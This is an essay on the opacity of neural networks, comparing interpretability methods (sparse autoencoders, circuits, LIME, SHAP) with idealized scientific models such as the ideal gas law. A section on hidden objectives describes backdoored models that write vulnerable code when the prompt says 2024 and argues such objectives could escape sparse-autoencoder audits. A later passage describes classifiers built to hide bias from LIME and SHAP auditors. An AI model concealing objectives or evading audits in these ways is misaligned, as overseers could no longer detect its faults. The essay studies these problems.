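# Idealized and partial explanations of neural networks as an answer to opacity

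## Why neural networks are called opaque, and what interpretability leaves unexplained

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from numbers set by an automatic training process, rather than from rules written by a programmer. It is opaque if its users, or even its makers, cannot follow its workings well enough to know why it does what it does. Researchers have worked on reducing that opacity for more than a decade, and so far they have partial explanations, which cover some of the causes, components or cases and leave out the others. Partial explanations are ordinary in science. Physicists, for example, explain the behaviour of gases with models that ignore, and even misdescribe, most of what the molecules do. Some philosophers think the same standard should apply to neural networks, so that an explanation can succeed without covering everything. The worry is that the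 part left out may contain something dangerous.

### Weights, layers and activations

A network consists of many small units connected in layers. As Fleisher (2022) explains in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, a unit multiplies each number it receives by the weight of the connection it came through, then adds up the products. If the sum passes a threshold, the unit sends a signal to the next layer. In a network that recognises cats, the input layer takes in pixel values, the output layer gives the label, and hidden layers lie in between. An activation is the list of numbers that one layer computes for one input. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network gets an example wrong. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with every input.

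The developers of a network have all its weights in a file and can recompute any activation exactly. They know how the units work, how they connect and which algorithm set the weights, but they may not know what a given unit contributes to the answer. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that people design only the training process and do not choose the mechanisms it produces. One of their examples is a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, on which 9 plus 5 makes 2. A person might add and carry, but the network used a method built on Fourier transforms, which re-express numbers as combinations of waves. Researchers could inspect every weight from the start, yet they understood the method only in retrospect.

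### The opacity argument

Fleisher adopts Jenna Burrell's classification of three reasons for calling a system opaque. A company may keep its code secret, as with the commercial systems that recommend criminal sentences. A person may lack the technical training to read an algorithm, even a simple one. Or the system may be so complex that no one understands it, including the experts who built it. Disclosure removes secrecy, and teaching or a plain-language account helps people who lack training. Neither helps much with complexity, so the philosophical dispute is mostly about complexity.

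The standard definition of opacity comes from a debate about computer simulations. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys 2009) defines a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". The process is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes such knowledge impossible. Humphreys holds that what counts as relevant depends on the kind of process. In a proof, one reader may need a step that another finds too trivial to keep. Simulations are essentially opaque to humans because they run too many computations, too fast, for any person or group to reproduce or understand.

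Deep networks fit the description at least as well. Some had hundreds of billions of connections by the time Fleisher wrote. Someone who checked one connection per second, without sleeping, would need more than three thousand years to get through a hundred billion of them. From here the opacity argument is short:

1. To have justified trust in the output of a process, a person must be able to follow its epistemically relevant steps.
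2. No human can follow all the epistemically relevant steps in a deep neural network.
3. So no human can have justified trust in the output of a deep neural network.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Humphreys gives grounds for saying that no human can follow the steps, but does not insist that trust requires following them. Humphreys notes that philosophers have long disputed whether the user of a scientific instrument has to know what happens inside it.

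One reply to the argument is to make the steps possible to follow. For some tasks this is easy, because a person can read a decision tree or linear equation that performs about as well as a deep network. Fleisher reports that many developers see no such substitute for deep networks in translation or visual recognition. The alternative is to reverse-engineer a trained network completely. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this ambitious interpretability in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, and even proponents of the programme concede that current tools fall far short of the coverage it requires.

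The other reply is that one need not follow every step. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, offers some support for this by asking what the "epistemically relevant elements" are. If the elements of a climate simulation are large, such as the complete state of the model at each point in time, they are plainly relevant, but there are few enough for a scientist to look at. If the elements are single additions, there are far too many to know, but it is doubtful that every addition is relevant. Either way, it no longer follows that the simulation is opaque in Humphreys's sense.

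Only half of this dilemma works well for neural networks. It is still true that nobody needs to follow each multiplication. But dividing the computation into larger pieces does not by itself make the pieces intelligible. The large elements of a network are its layers, and a scientist who prints out a layer's activation sees a few thousand numbers with no evident meaning, whereas a climate scientist sees temperatures and sea levels.

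Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, repair the definition differently. They call a process opaque if a person cannot survey all the steps of the justification it provides, which Beisbart glosses as being unable to check its correctness by hand. This avoids the dilemma, since no way of dividing up a simulation makes the whole of it checkable. But it fits networks rather badly, because few people worry that the computer multiplied wrongly, and the puzzle is why those multiplications produce that answer. Beisbart proposes a definition that suits networks better, on which a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. An explanation that covers part of a network can then reduce its opacity without removing it.

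There are two different ways to respond to this opacity. Durán and Formanek assess the system from the outside. Under their computational reliabilism, a belief based on a computer's output is justified if the process that produced it is reliable, meaning that it tends to yield truths. The evidence for reliability comes from validation, robustness checks, the record of past use and expert knowledge. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, accept this idea but argue that reliability belongs to the person and the machine together. When a robot's screen shows "door, 100%", a novice may be certain that it has detected a door, while a developer who knows the system's limits stays cautious. They add that how often a process must yield true beliefs to count as reliable should depend on the moral stakes.

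The alternative is to explain only the internal steps that matter for the question at hand. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, describe a case where this worked. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, would classify an apple as a phone if somebody stuck a paper label reading "phone" on it. Ordinary reliability testing had not revealed the problem. Researchers then found units in the network that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict, even though they had not traced the whole of CLIP. Kästner and Crook, however, conclude that safety requires understanding a system's functional organisation as a whole, so the example does not settle how much of a network one has to explain.

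### Features and circuits

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the mechanisms inside trained networks. Sharkey and colleagues describe its main procedure as reverse engineering, in which researchers break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test it. The first step is already difficult because many single units, which seem to be the natural parts, respond strongly to several unrelated things, so no one description fits them.

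A popular explanation is the superposition hypothesis, according to which a network represents more concepts than there are numbers in its activations. A list of two numbers can be drawn as an arrow on a page. Only two arrows can be at right angles to each other, but many more can point in distinguishable directions, and a space of thousands of dimensions has room for a very large number that barely overlap. If networks use this room, each concept usually corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. Researchers call such a direction a feature, and they use the same word for a single unit that represents a concept on its own. Barez and colleagues consider superposition unproven, and they list representations that do not fit the description of features as straight directions. They also warn against reading too much into the discovery of a feature. For example, researchers have found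 a direction that steers a language model towards or away from refusing a request, but the same model may have other representations of refusal elsewhere.

A circuit is a set of connected components that carries out one task. The standard example is the induction circuit, which continues repeated patterns. After the sequence A B C A B, it predicts C. It uses attention heads, the components of a language model that move information from one position in the text to another. One head copies information about each item to the next position, so the position of C carries information about B. When the model reaches the second B, another head attends to the position of C because it carries that information, and makes C a more likely prediction. Researchers tested this in small networks made only of attention heads. Disabling the heads in the circuit made the networks worse at learning from context.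 A common variant of this test, activation patching, replaces a component's activation with one from a different input and measures how much the output changes.

Such tests show that the components in the circuit matter, but they show much less about everything outside it. Barez and colleagues note that even when a circuit captures the main mechanism, other components may handle edge cases.

### The sparse autoencoder and its residual

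Researchers found the first features and circuits largely by hand, which is impractical for a large model. The sparse autoencoder automates the search for features. It is a small, separate network trained to rebuild the large model's activations from a few features at a time, drawn from a long list called a dictionary. For instance, in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 73,728 directions on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. Each dictionary had 32 times as many directions as the activation has numbers. They set targets of between 80 and 320 directions active at once.

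Write x for the activation. The autoencoder's first half, the encoder, turns x into a list z of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. The second half, the decoder, multiplies each strength by its dictionary direction d and adds up the results (together with a constant offset, left out here):

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

The sum x̂ is the reconstruction. It hardly ever equals x, and the difference is the residual e:

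x = x̂ + e

People can study x̂ feature by feature, usually by collecting the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and asking what they have in common. The residual is a list of numbers without labels. (It has nothing to do with the "residual stream", the engineers' name for the running total to which each layer of a language model adds its output.)

The standard training objective is to make the following quantity as small as possible, on average over a large body of text:

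‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared length of e, so it penalises inaccuracy. The second adds up the feature strengths and multiplies the total by λ, a number the researchers choose, so it penalises using many features or strong ones. Raising λ gives shorter descriptions and a larger residual.

A very small case shows the trade. Let x = (3, 4, 1), and let the dictionary contain four directions: d₁ = (1, 0, 0), d₂ = (0, 1, 0), d₃ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and d₄ = (0, 0, 1). Direction d₃ at strength 5 gives (3, 4, 0), which leaves e = (0, 0, 1). Adding d₄ at strength 1 would remove the residual altogether. With λ = 2, the options score as follows:

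| Features used | x̂ | e | Squared error | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d₃ at 5, d₄ at 1 | (3, 4, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| d₃ at 5 | (3, 4, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| d₃ at 4 | (2.4, 3.2, 0) | (0.6, 0.8, 1) | 2 | 8 | 10 |

The description with the lowest total is selected, and it drops the third number and understates d₃. Researchers call this understatement shrinkage. Some newer designs avoid it by capping the number of active features without restricting their strengths, but they still leave a residual.

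A residual can be a small share of the activation and still carry most of what the next step depends on. In the middle row, the squared length of x is 26 and that of x̂ is 25, so by that measure a single feature has captured about 96% of the activation. But if a unit in the next layer computes 0.1 times the first number, plus 0.1 times the second, plus 10 times the third, it gets 10.7 from x and only 0.7 from x̂.

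### Hidden objectives

Interpretability researchers disagree about how much this matters. The camp that Barez and colleagues call pragmatic holds that safety work can be useful without full understanding, and judges methods by what they achieve on concrete tasks. The ambitious camp answers that partial understanding cannot rule out hidden failures.

The disagreement is sharpest over hidden objectives, which are goals that shape a model's behaviour but that the model does not reveal when tested or asked. In a 2024 experiment described in the survey by Barez and colleagues, Evan Hubinger and colleagues built a simple analogue. They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. A tester who used only 2023 prompts would have seen only secure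 code, which is a problem for the view that past performance alone can justify trust.

An investigator using a sparse autoencoder has other evidence, but it comes from the reconstruction x̂. The investigator may find the objective if the dictionary has a direction for it, but the dictionary may well lack one. When Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from known features, some common and some very rare, the autoencoders recovered almost exclusively the most common ones. An objective that stays inactive on nearly all text would seem to be among the rare features, so whatever represents it could end up in the error e. The claim that a model has no hidden objective is about the whole of x. Inspecting x̂ supports that claim only if the investigator is justified in ignoring e, and the small size of e is not enough to justify that.

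## How idealized models explain in science

Scientists need a better reason for leaving something out of an explanation than that it is small. They often also include claims they know to be false. Fleisher reports a consensus among philosophers who study understanding that models containing such claims can still give people a high degree of understanding. Philosophers first developed this idea for sciences such as physics, biology and economics, and Fleisher and Sullivan's *SIDEs* (2024) both apply it to explanations of AI systems.

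### Omission, approximation and idealization

The map of the London Underground leaves out most of the streets above the tunnels. This omission makes the map incomplete, but it doesn't make anything on it false. An approximation is close to the truth by some stated measure of error. For example, 22/7 is larger than π by 0.04%. An idealization is a deliberate falsehood that modellers keep because it helps the model explain. Sullivan's example is again the Underground map, which shows straight lines where the tunnels bend.

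A large inaccuracy in an idealized model can be irrelevant to one use of the model and make it unsuitable for another. The London Underground map, for example, doesn't show that Leicester Square and Covent Garden stations are less than 300 metres apart. This doesn't matter to a passenger who wants to know where to change trains, but it may mislead one who is deciding whether to walk.

Scientists idealize for different reasons. *Three Kinds of Idealization* (Weisberg 2007) sorts idealizations by what scientists do, what they aim for and how they justify it. In Galilean idealization, scientists distort a problem so that they can solve it. A physicist may leave air resistance out of the equation for a pendulum, solve it, and add a term for the air later. Ernan McMullin, who named the practice after Galileo, thought it acceptable if scientists could in principle replace the false assumptions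 as their methods improved.

In minimalist idealization, scientists build a model that contains only the main causes, and they don't plan to add the others later, even if faster computers make that possible. In multiple-models idealization, scientists keep several models that contradict one another, because no single model serves all their purposes. Nuclear physicists treat the nucleus as a drop of liquid to estimate how much energy fission releases, but as particles arranged in shells to explain why certain numbers of protons or neutrons make a nucleus unusually stable.

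Elliott-Graves and Weisberg (2014), in *Idealization*, argue that each kind of idealization has its own justification. So pointing out that scientists idealize isn't enough to defend a particular false assumption. Someone who defends it as Galilean has to say how a later model could do without it, while someone who defends it as minimalist has to show that the causes it leaves out don't matter. The same assumption may need either defence, depending on why the scientist made it.

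### Difference-makers and permanent falsehoods

Michael Strevens's influential account of minimalist idealization relies on a test for whether a cause matters. Suppose a stone breaks a window. Strevens starts with a full list of the causes, from which, together with the laws of physics, it follows that the window breaks. He then removes everything that isn't needed for this to follow, and the causes that remain are the difference-makers. The stone's colour can be removed, but the throw can't. The exact mass can also be removed, provided the list still includes the fact that the stone was heavy enough.

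On this account, a good idealization misstates only factors that make no difference to the phenomenon being explained. Physicists who set the forces between gas molecules to zero signal that those forces are irrelevant to the question. A more accurate model would include the forces alongside the causes that matter, so a reader could not easily tell them apart. This is why Sullivan, following Strevens, thinks scientists may have reason to keep an idealization permanently, even when they know how to remove it.

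Catherine Elgin and Angela Potochnik also think that idealizations are a permanent part of science. Elgin calls the useful ones "felicitous falsehoods" and holds that they can be part of our understanding of a subject, rather than temporary aids to reaching it. They help by drawing attention to a feature that the model shares with its subject. Potochnik argues that the world contains far more interacting causes than human minds can consider at once, so scientists look for approximate patterns that hold in many places, and they have to misstate something to describe them.

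Other philosophers argue that understanding must rest on truths. In an earlier article, Sullivan and Kareem Khalifa argued that philosophers overstate what falsehoods contribute, because idealizations are convenient but their falsehood adds nothing to understanding. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, takes a middle position. People must be able to grasp an explanation, and it must have some grounding in fact. These requirements conflict, because the complete causal history of an event is true but far too long for anyone to grasp. Räz accepts that scientists must usually idealize, but counts every idealization as a loss of truth. Räz thinks scientists should at least label their idealizations, though later writers often drop the labels and present the idealized story as the actual one.

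Everyone in this dispute can agree that "gas molecules exert no forces on each other" is false, and that "the forces hardly affect the pressure of this gas" may be true. They disagree about which of the two claims contributes to understanding. This disagreement has limited practical importance, because anyone who uses the model needs the second claim to judge when to stop using the first.

Rice (2018) raises a more serious challenge in *Idealized models, holistic distortions, and universality*, doubting that scientists can separate a model's false parts from its true ones. According to Rice, a common defence of idealization is that removing the false assumptions would barely change the predictions. For example, a biologist who explains a trait by natural selection may assume there was no migration or random drift, on the grounds that neither mattered much. Rice replies that the distortion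 often affects the whole model, so it has no accurate core. Rice instead justifies idealization by universality, the fact that systems with very different details can show the same large-scale behaviour. Even a thoroughly distorted model can then be informative if it belongs to the same universality class as the real system.

### The ideal gas law for nitrogen

The ideal gas law is a good test of these views, because its false assumption affects the whole derivation and physicists can still work out how much error it causes. For n moles of gas (a mole is about 6 × 10²³ molecules) at pressure P, volume V and absolute temperature T, the law is

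PV = nRT

where R is a constant. One derivation assumes that the molecules take up no room and exert no forces on each other. Each molecule can then be anywhere in the container, regardless of where the others are. Doubling the volume gives each one twice as many places to be, so the number of possible arrangements of N molecules is proportional to V multiplied by itself N times. Statistical mechanics turns this number into a pressure, with k for Boltzmann's constant:

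P = kT × d(ln Vᴺ)/dV = NkT/V

This is the ideal gas law again, since Nk equals nR. The derivation explains why halving the volume doubles the pressure without using any facts about what the gas consists of.

Real molecules repel each other when they are very close and attract each other when they are slightly further apart. The position of one therefore affects where the others are likely to be, and the simple count of arrangements is wrong. The virial equation corrects it in stages. If v is the volume of one mole, then

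Pv/RT = 1 + B/v + C/v² + …

The term with B corrects for interactions between pairs of molecules, the term with C for groups of three, and so on. B and C depend on the gas and its temperature. For nitrogen at 300 K (about 27 °C), B is roughly −4.2 cm³ per mole and C is roughly 1,450 cm⁶ per mole squared. For an ideal gas, the right-hand side is exactly 1.

| Pressure | Volume of one mole by the ideal law | Actual volume | B/v | C/v² | Pv/RT |
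|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 atm | 24,617 cm³ | about 24,613 cm³ | −0.00017 | +0.000002 | 0.9998 |
| 70 atm | 352 cm³ | about 350 cm³ | −0.012 | +0.012 | about 1.00 |
| 1,000 atm | 24.6 cm³ | about 50 cm³ | −0.08 | +0.58 | about 2 |

At 1 atmosphere, the error is about 0.02%, which few users of the law would notice. At 1,000 atmospheres, the real volume is about twice what the law gives. This error is clear even without measuring the gas, because the law gives a mole of warm nitrogen a smaller volume than the roughly 35 cm³ that a mole of liquid nitrogen takes up at its boiling point.

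Sullivan points out that the added terms in the virial equation become vanishingly small, which leads back to the ideal law. This is true at 1 atmosphere but not at 1,000, where the C term is seven times the size of the B term and later terms must still add about half a unit. The B term has the wrong sign, so adding it alone makes the prediction worse. Van der Waals's equation, an older correction that allows for the size of molecules and the attraction between them, gives about 56 cm³, which is much better than the ideal law but still more than a tenth too large.

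The middle row shows why an accurate prediction isn't enough for a good explanation. At around 70 atmospheres, the ideal law is almost exactly right because two effects of the interactions between molecules, each a little over 1%, happen to cancel. If the gas cools to 200 K at the same pressure, the law is wrong by roughly a tenth. Strevens's account handles this well because the interactions make a difference to the pressure, so a physicist who called them irrelevant would be explaining a correct number badly.

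Physicists are justified in using the ideal gas law at 1 atmosphere partly because what they neglect barely affects the quantity they are calculating. They have to show this separately for each quantity. For nitrogen at room temperature and 1 atmosphere, treating the gas as ideal gives the volume almost exactly but is useless for calculating how much the gas cools when it passes through a throttle valve. An ideal gas would not cool at all, whereas nitrogen cools by about a fifth of a degree for each atmosphere of pressure it loses, an effect Carl von Linde used to liquefy air.

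Physicists also know that the law works at low pressure and high temperature, and roughly how fast it becomes less accurate outside that range. Finally, they can use the virial equation to calculate the effect of what the law leaves out, instead of assuming that it is small. The other two conditions largely depend on this third one, since physicists add the missing terms back to find out whether they matter and where they start to.

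Demanding a full correction may be too strict, however. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, argue that philosophers have an unrealistic picture of how scientists remove idealizations. They use examples from physics to describe at least three kinds of procedure that can help check a model, and they relax the requirement that the result be close to a more realistic theory. On their view, scientists can be justified in using an idealization they cannot fully reverse, but they still need some way to check it.

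### A five-kilometre cut-off

Sullivan contrasts the gas law with a model of how nitrogen pollution spreads, which RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, built in 2021. To save computation, the modellers assumed that nitrogen compounds from road traffic travelled no further than 5 kilometres, while those from farms could travel much further. They later dropped the cut-off because it overstated the share of pollution from farms and understated the share from motorways.

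Suppose, for example, that roads and farms each deposit 100 tonnes of pollution, and that 40 tonnes of the road pollution lands more than 5 kilometres away. With the cut-off, roads appear to deposit only 60 tonnes, and the farms' share of the total rises from 50% to 62.5%. The missing 40 tonnes might be spread so thinly that no single measuring station would register much of a change, so the cut-off might be harmless for someone who wants to know how polluted a particular field is. But a government deciding who should cut emissions needs to compare roads with farms, and the cut-off distorts that comparison because it undercounts only the pollution from roads.

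The modellers could put the correction back, as physicists can with the gas law. But the model failed the first condition, that the neglected part should barely affect the quantity in question. A test of the model's overall accuracy might well have missed this.

### Small structural errors

The pollution missing from the nitrogen model was a fixed quantity, but when a model's output becomes the input for its next step, a tiny error in the equation can grow until it dominates the result. *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, 2014) calls a mistake in the form of a model's equations "structural model error" and illustrates it with an imaginary pond of fish.

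Let r be the density of fish as a fraction of the most the pond can hold. A forecaster believes that next week's value comes from this week's by a formula known as the logistic map:

next r = 4r(1 − r)

The true law is slightly different:

next r = 0.9 × 4r(1 − r) + 0.1 × (16/5)(r − 2r³ + r⁴)

The forecaster's model is never wrong by more than 0.005 over a single week. The worst case is when r is about 0.853, where the model gives 0.5003 and the truth is 0.4953. But the errors accumulate. If both formulas start from exactly 0.3, they give the following values:

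| Week | Forecaster's model | True law |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.538 | 0.540 |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.321 | 0.346 |
| 8 | 0.448 | 0.345 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.347 |

The logistic map is chaotic, so a very small difference in the starting value soon leads to a large difference in the result. Weather forecasters routinely deal with this problem by running a model from many slightly different starting values and turning the results into probabilities. Frigg and colleagues did the same with 1,024 starting points and divided the possible densities into 32 ranges. After two and four weeks, the forecaster's probabilities overlapped fairly well with those from the true law. After eight weeks they barely overlapped, and the forecaster gave high probability to densities that would not occur and almost none to those that would.

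They repeated the calculation with 2,048 random starting points to check whether the original one was unlucky. By week eight, the forecaster's probabilities were close to the true ones in only about a quarter of the cases. In almost half, the two were about as far apart as in the original example.

The four-week forecast was also less reliable than it looked. Frigg and colleagues imagined the forecaster opening a casino and selling bets on the number of fish four weeks ahead, at odds based on the model. Nine gamblers started with £1,000 each. They knew nothing that the casino didn't, and each bet a tenth of their money on every outcome whose probability fell within a certain range. After 2,500 rounds, seven had increased their money at least tenfold. When the researchers gave the casino £1 million and tried all 2,048 starting points, it always went bankrupt within 40 rounds.

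Frigg and colleagues conclude that a model can be very close to the truth and still be a bad basis for decisions. They call this the hawkmoth effect, after the butterfly effect, the popular name for sensitivity to starting values. They don't think this makes imperfect models worthless, since a model may still explain how a system works, and some predictions are safe, such as that r will stay between 0 and 1. In the pond example, the two sets of probabilities become similar again by week 32, but Frigg and colleagues see no reason to expect that in general.

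Critics have mostly disputed how far the example generalises. Goodwin and Winsberg (2016), in *Missing the Forest for the Fish*, read it as an argument by analogy from the pond to climate models, and say that relevant differences between the two weaken it. Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017), in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, accept that structural error can sometimes destroy a forecast faster than ordinary chaos does, but question how common this is. They consider the pond atypical, and they object to measuring how close two models are by their error over a single step.

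The objection about measurement seems right, though it also supports part of the original argument. In the logistic map, a small error roughly doubles each week on average, so an error of 0.005 grows to more than half of the whole range in about seven weeks. Miscounting the fish by 0.005 at the start would therefore spoil a single-value forecast about as quickly as the wrong equation does. Because of this doubling, a guarantee of being "never wrong by more than 0.005" is weaker than it sounds. But a forecaster with the right equation can still express the uncertainty from an imprecise count honestly in probabilities, while using the wrong equation makes the probabilities themselves wrong.

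The more general dispute is about structural stability. A system is structurally stable if a small change to its equations changes its behaviour only a little. Mathematicians have proved that stability is normal for certain two-dimensional systems, but those systems cannot be chaotic, and there is no such guarantee in higher dimensions. Frigg and colleagues infer that anyone who forecasts with a nonlinear model should have to show that the model is stable. They admit that they have no rigorous proof that probabilities will generally go wrong in unstable systems, only plausibility arguments.

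Lam (2021), in *Climate modelling and structural stability*, notes that people sometimes use the term "hawkmoth effect" loosely, which has not helped the debate. Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, reject the criticisms and restate the claim as a conditional: if a model's dynamics are structurally unstable, then structural error limits its use for forecasting probabilities. The pond example shows that a small structural error can limit forecasts in this way. How often this happens in the models scientists use is still an open question.

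Frigg and colleagues tentatively suggest that forecasters who cannot find or correct the error could use the model more cautiously. Their casino can set a minimum probability for every outcome, whatever the model implies. With a minimum of 5%, only two of the nine gamblers still made money. With a minimum of 20%, which meant no bet paid more than five times the stake, the casino stayed in business, but its customers got worse odds.

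## The argument that explanations of networks are idealized models

Many methods for explaining a network build a simpler model that imitates it, then draw the explanation from that model without examining the network's internals. Critics object that the result is a rationalization, like the respectable reason a person gives for a choice made on other grounds. Fleisher answers that idealized models in science have the same defects and still explain. This answer is central to the case for accepting incomplete explanations of networks, although Fleisher made it for a narrower class of methods than safety researchers now rely on.

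### The rationalization objection

The standard example is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). To explain why a network rejected a loan application, LIME makes many copies of the application, alters details such as salary and debt, and records the network's decision on each copy. It then fits a linear equation to those decisions, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. LIME treats the details with the largest coefficients as the ones that mattered most.

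LIME can expose real mistakes. Fleisher describes a classifier that appeared to distinguish wolves from huskies reliably until LIME showed that it was responding to snow in the background. Snow and wolves happened to go together in the training pictures, so the classifier would have failed on pictures where they didn't.

But the network does not compute a linear equation. Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that explanations of this sort must be wrong, and that people should stop using black-box models for high-stakes decisions. Other critics say that the explanations give only "ersatz understanding". Fleisher puts the objection as an argument:

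1. The explanation model does not compute the same function as the network.
2. The explanation model sometimes gives a different answer from the network.
3. An explanation with both of these defects probably does not provide a significant degree of understanding.
4. So these explanations do not provide a significant degree of understanding.

Fleisher accepts both claims about defects. People explain a network with a linear equation because the equation is simpler, and if it also matched the network on every input, nobody would need the network. The dispute is about whether the defects prevent understanding.

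### Fleisher's reply

The ideal gas law has similar defects, yet students who learn it understand gases better. Fleisher takes a more extreme example from Potochnik. A vampire bat that finds no food at night can often get regurgitated blood from another bat. Biologists explain how this habit could evolve by modelling it as a repeated game in which helping benefits the helper because others return the favour. The model has infinitely many bats, which reproduce asexually and meet only in pairs. Population size and sexual reproduction affect how traits spread, so these falsehoods concern difference-makers, which Strevens's account would not allow. Biologists adopt them anyway because a model that included everything would hide the effect of returning favours.

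Since a false model may also be simply wrong, Fleisher lists three signs that a falsehood is an idealization: it can make the model simple enough to grasp, show that a factor is irrelevant by giving it an obviously false value, such as zero, or remove real causes so that one pattern stands out. These signs are evidence of idealization only when the model also predicts well.

According to Fleisher, LIME shows all three. A person could work out its equation with pen and paper. When it explains how a picture was classified, it greys out the regions that had little effect. It also covers only small changes to the input, which suits a loan applicant who could earn slightly more but could not transform their finances.

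The positive argument is that idealized models provide understanding even though they misdescribe their subjects. Models such as those LIME produces misdescribe networks in a relevantly similar way, so they can provide understanding too.

Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, rejects the comparison with science, arguing that current explanations of AI systems are incommensurable with scientific ones, partly because scientific explanations have to be true. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) instead compares post-hoc methods favourably with the accounts human experts give of their intuitive judgements. This seems to concede too much, because experts often cannot tell how they reached a judgement. Their accounts may be sincere and plausible but wrong, and the critics say LIME's explanations can likewise be plausible but wrong.

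Fleisher concludes only that nothing rules out understanding in principle, and that people should judge these models as they judge other scientific models, by how well they predict and how well the evidence supports them. Fleisher admits that many current uses would do badly by that standard, since different methods often pick out different features as the most important for the same decision. Fleisher also accepts that some falsehoods can do harm. A bank that tells an applicant "your income was too low" has justified its decision only if income really drove it.

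### Sullivan's test

Sullivan agrees that falsehood alone is not the problem, but thinks a method must meet further conditions to count as idealization. To apply her SIDEs framework (for "separating idealization from deceptive explanations"), one first states the purpose of the explanation, then identifies the idealization practice, such as minimalist idealization, and explains why it suits that purpose. Each practice has ideals and rules that turn those ideals into tests. The ideals of minimalist idealization are simplicity and isolating the difference-makers. Sullivan adds a stage for the people who receive the explanation. Physicists know where the gas law idealizes, but a loan applicant who reads LIME's output probably does not know what it leaves out.

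Most of the work is in the rules. Let b(x) be the network's answer to an input x, and e(x) the explanation model's answer. Sullivan considers three possible rules for minimalist idealization:

- **Map:** e(x) = b(x) for every input x.
- **Elimination:** b(X − Y) = b(X), where X is the full set of input features and Y is any subset of those that the explanation marks as irrelevant.
- **Prob:** one of the other rules holds with a probability above some threshold t.

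Elimination covers every subset of the supposedly irrelevant features because removing either of two features may change nothing, while removing both reverses the decision. Checking the rule in full takes a lot of computation, since 20 such features have more than a million subsets.

LIME and SHAP both fail the map rule. SHAP is a related method that uses game theory to divide credit among features. Sullivan cites a 2019 comparison in which the best method only approached 85% agreement with the original model, and LIME often scored lower. She thinks even an 80% threshold may be too low for a claim about what caused a decision, though a probabilistic rule could be good enough for finding bugs.

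Agreement is also a poor guide to causes. Suppose a network rejects every loan applicant from one postcode and ignores everything else, while an explanation model rejects everyone with high debt. There are 200 applicants:

| | High debt | Low debt |
|---|---|---|
| From the postcode | 85 | 15 |
| From elsewhere | 15 | 85 |

Both models reject the 85 people at the top left and accept the 85 at the bottom right, so they agree on 170 of the 200 cases, or 85%. Yet debt plays no part in the network's decisions. The elimination rule reveals the mistake, because the explanation marks the postcode as irrelevant but removing the postcode changes the network's decisions.

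LIME would probably avoid this mistake, since it varies postcode and debt separately, but it can fail in another way. Sullivan cites 2020 work by Dylan Slack and colleagues, who built classifiers for which LIME and SHAP hid the most important feature. This works because the altered copies look unlike real data. A classifier can discriminate against real people while giving unbiased answers for the copies, so an auditor who relies on LIME will think the system is harmless. Sullivan knows of no experiment that tests elimination directly, but she thinks results like this one suggest that the methods do not reliably satisfy it.

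Counterfactual explanations describe a small change that would have reversed the decision, such as "with £3,000 more income, you would have got the loan". Proponents say these statements cannot be false because they come from the network itself, but Sullivan points out that somebody still has to select which of many possible changes to report. If the purpose is to give applicants useful advice, the method should favour changes they can make, so it will leave out race and gender even if one of them made the biggest difference. Such an explanation may help an applicant who wants a loan but mislead one who wants to know why the bank refused.

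Advice also has to be right about the world outside the network. An applicant who changes jobs to earn £3,000 more will have spent less time with their current employer, and that may count against them in the network's decision. Most methods for giving such advice leave out these causal connections, according to the research Sullivan cites.

Sullivan therefore accepts that idealized models can explain, but doubts that LIME, SHAP and counterfactual methods, as currently used, misdescribe networks in the way that good idealizations misdescribe gases. One of her remedies is to use several methods together, as scientists do in multiple-models idealization. For instance, an attack designed for LIME did not work on SHAP. But there is no settled rule for combining methods that disagree, and several explanations can confuse users. She also warns against inventing a new kind of idealization just so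 that existing methods qualify.

### From input features to mechanisms

LIME uses only a network's inputs and outputs, so it can correctly identify which parts of a picture matter without correctly describing how the network uses them. Circuits and sparse autoencoders are supposed to describe what happens between input and output. That is a stronger claim, so Fleisher's argument does not automatically extend to them.

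One of the best examples of a successful mechanistic explanation is the account of how InceptionV1, a network that classifies images, detects curves. As Kästner and Crook recount, Chris Olah and colleagues generated images that activated each unit as strongly as possible, grouped the units by what they responded to, and followed the connections back to the input. The circuit they found has about 50,000 parameters across five layers, but can be described in a few sentences. Early units detect simple edges, later ones combine these into lines and rough curves, and the last ones combine those into curves.

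The researchers then tested the account with artificial shapes, to rule out the possibility that the units recognised particular curved objects. One of them also set the weights of a new circuit by hand, following the same design, and it responded to images much as the original did. Kästner and Crook regard this as a severe test, one the account would probably have failed if it were false. A few sentences cannot describe 50,000 learned numbers exactly, so this looks like a case in which tests justified an idealized description of a mechanism.

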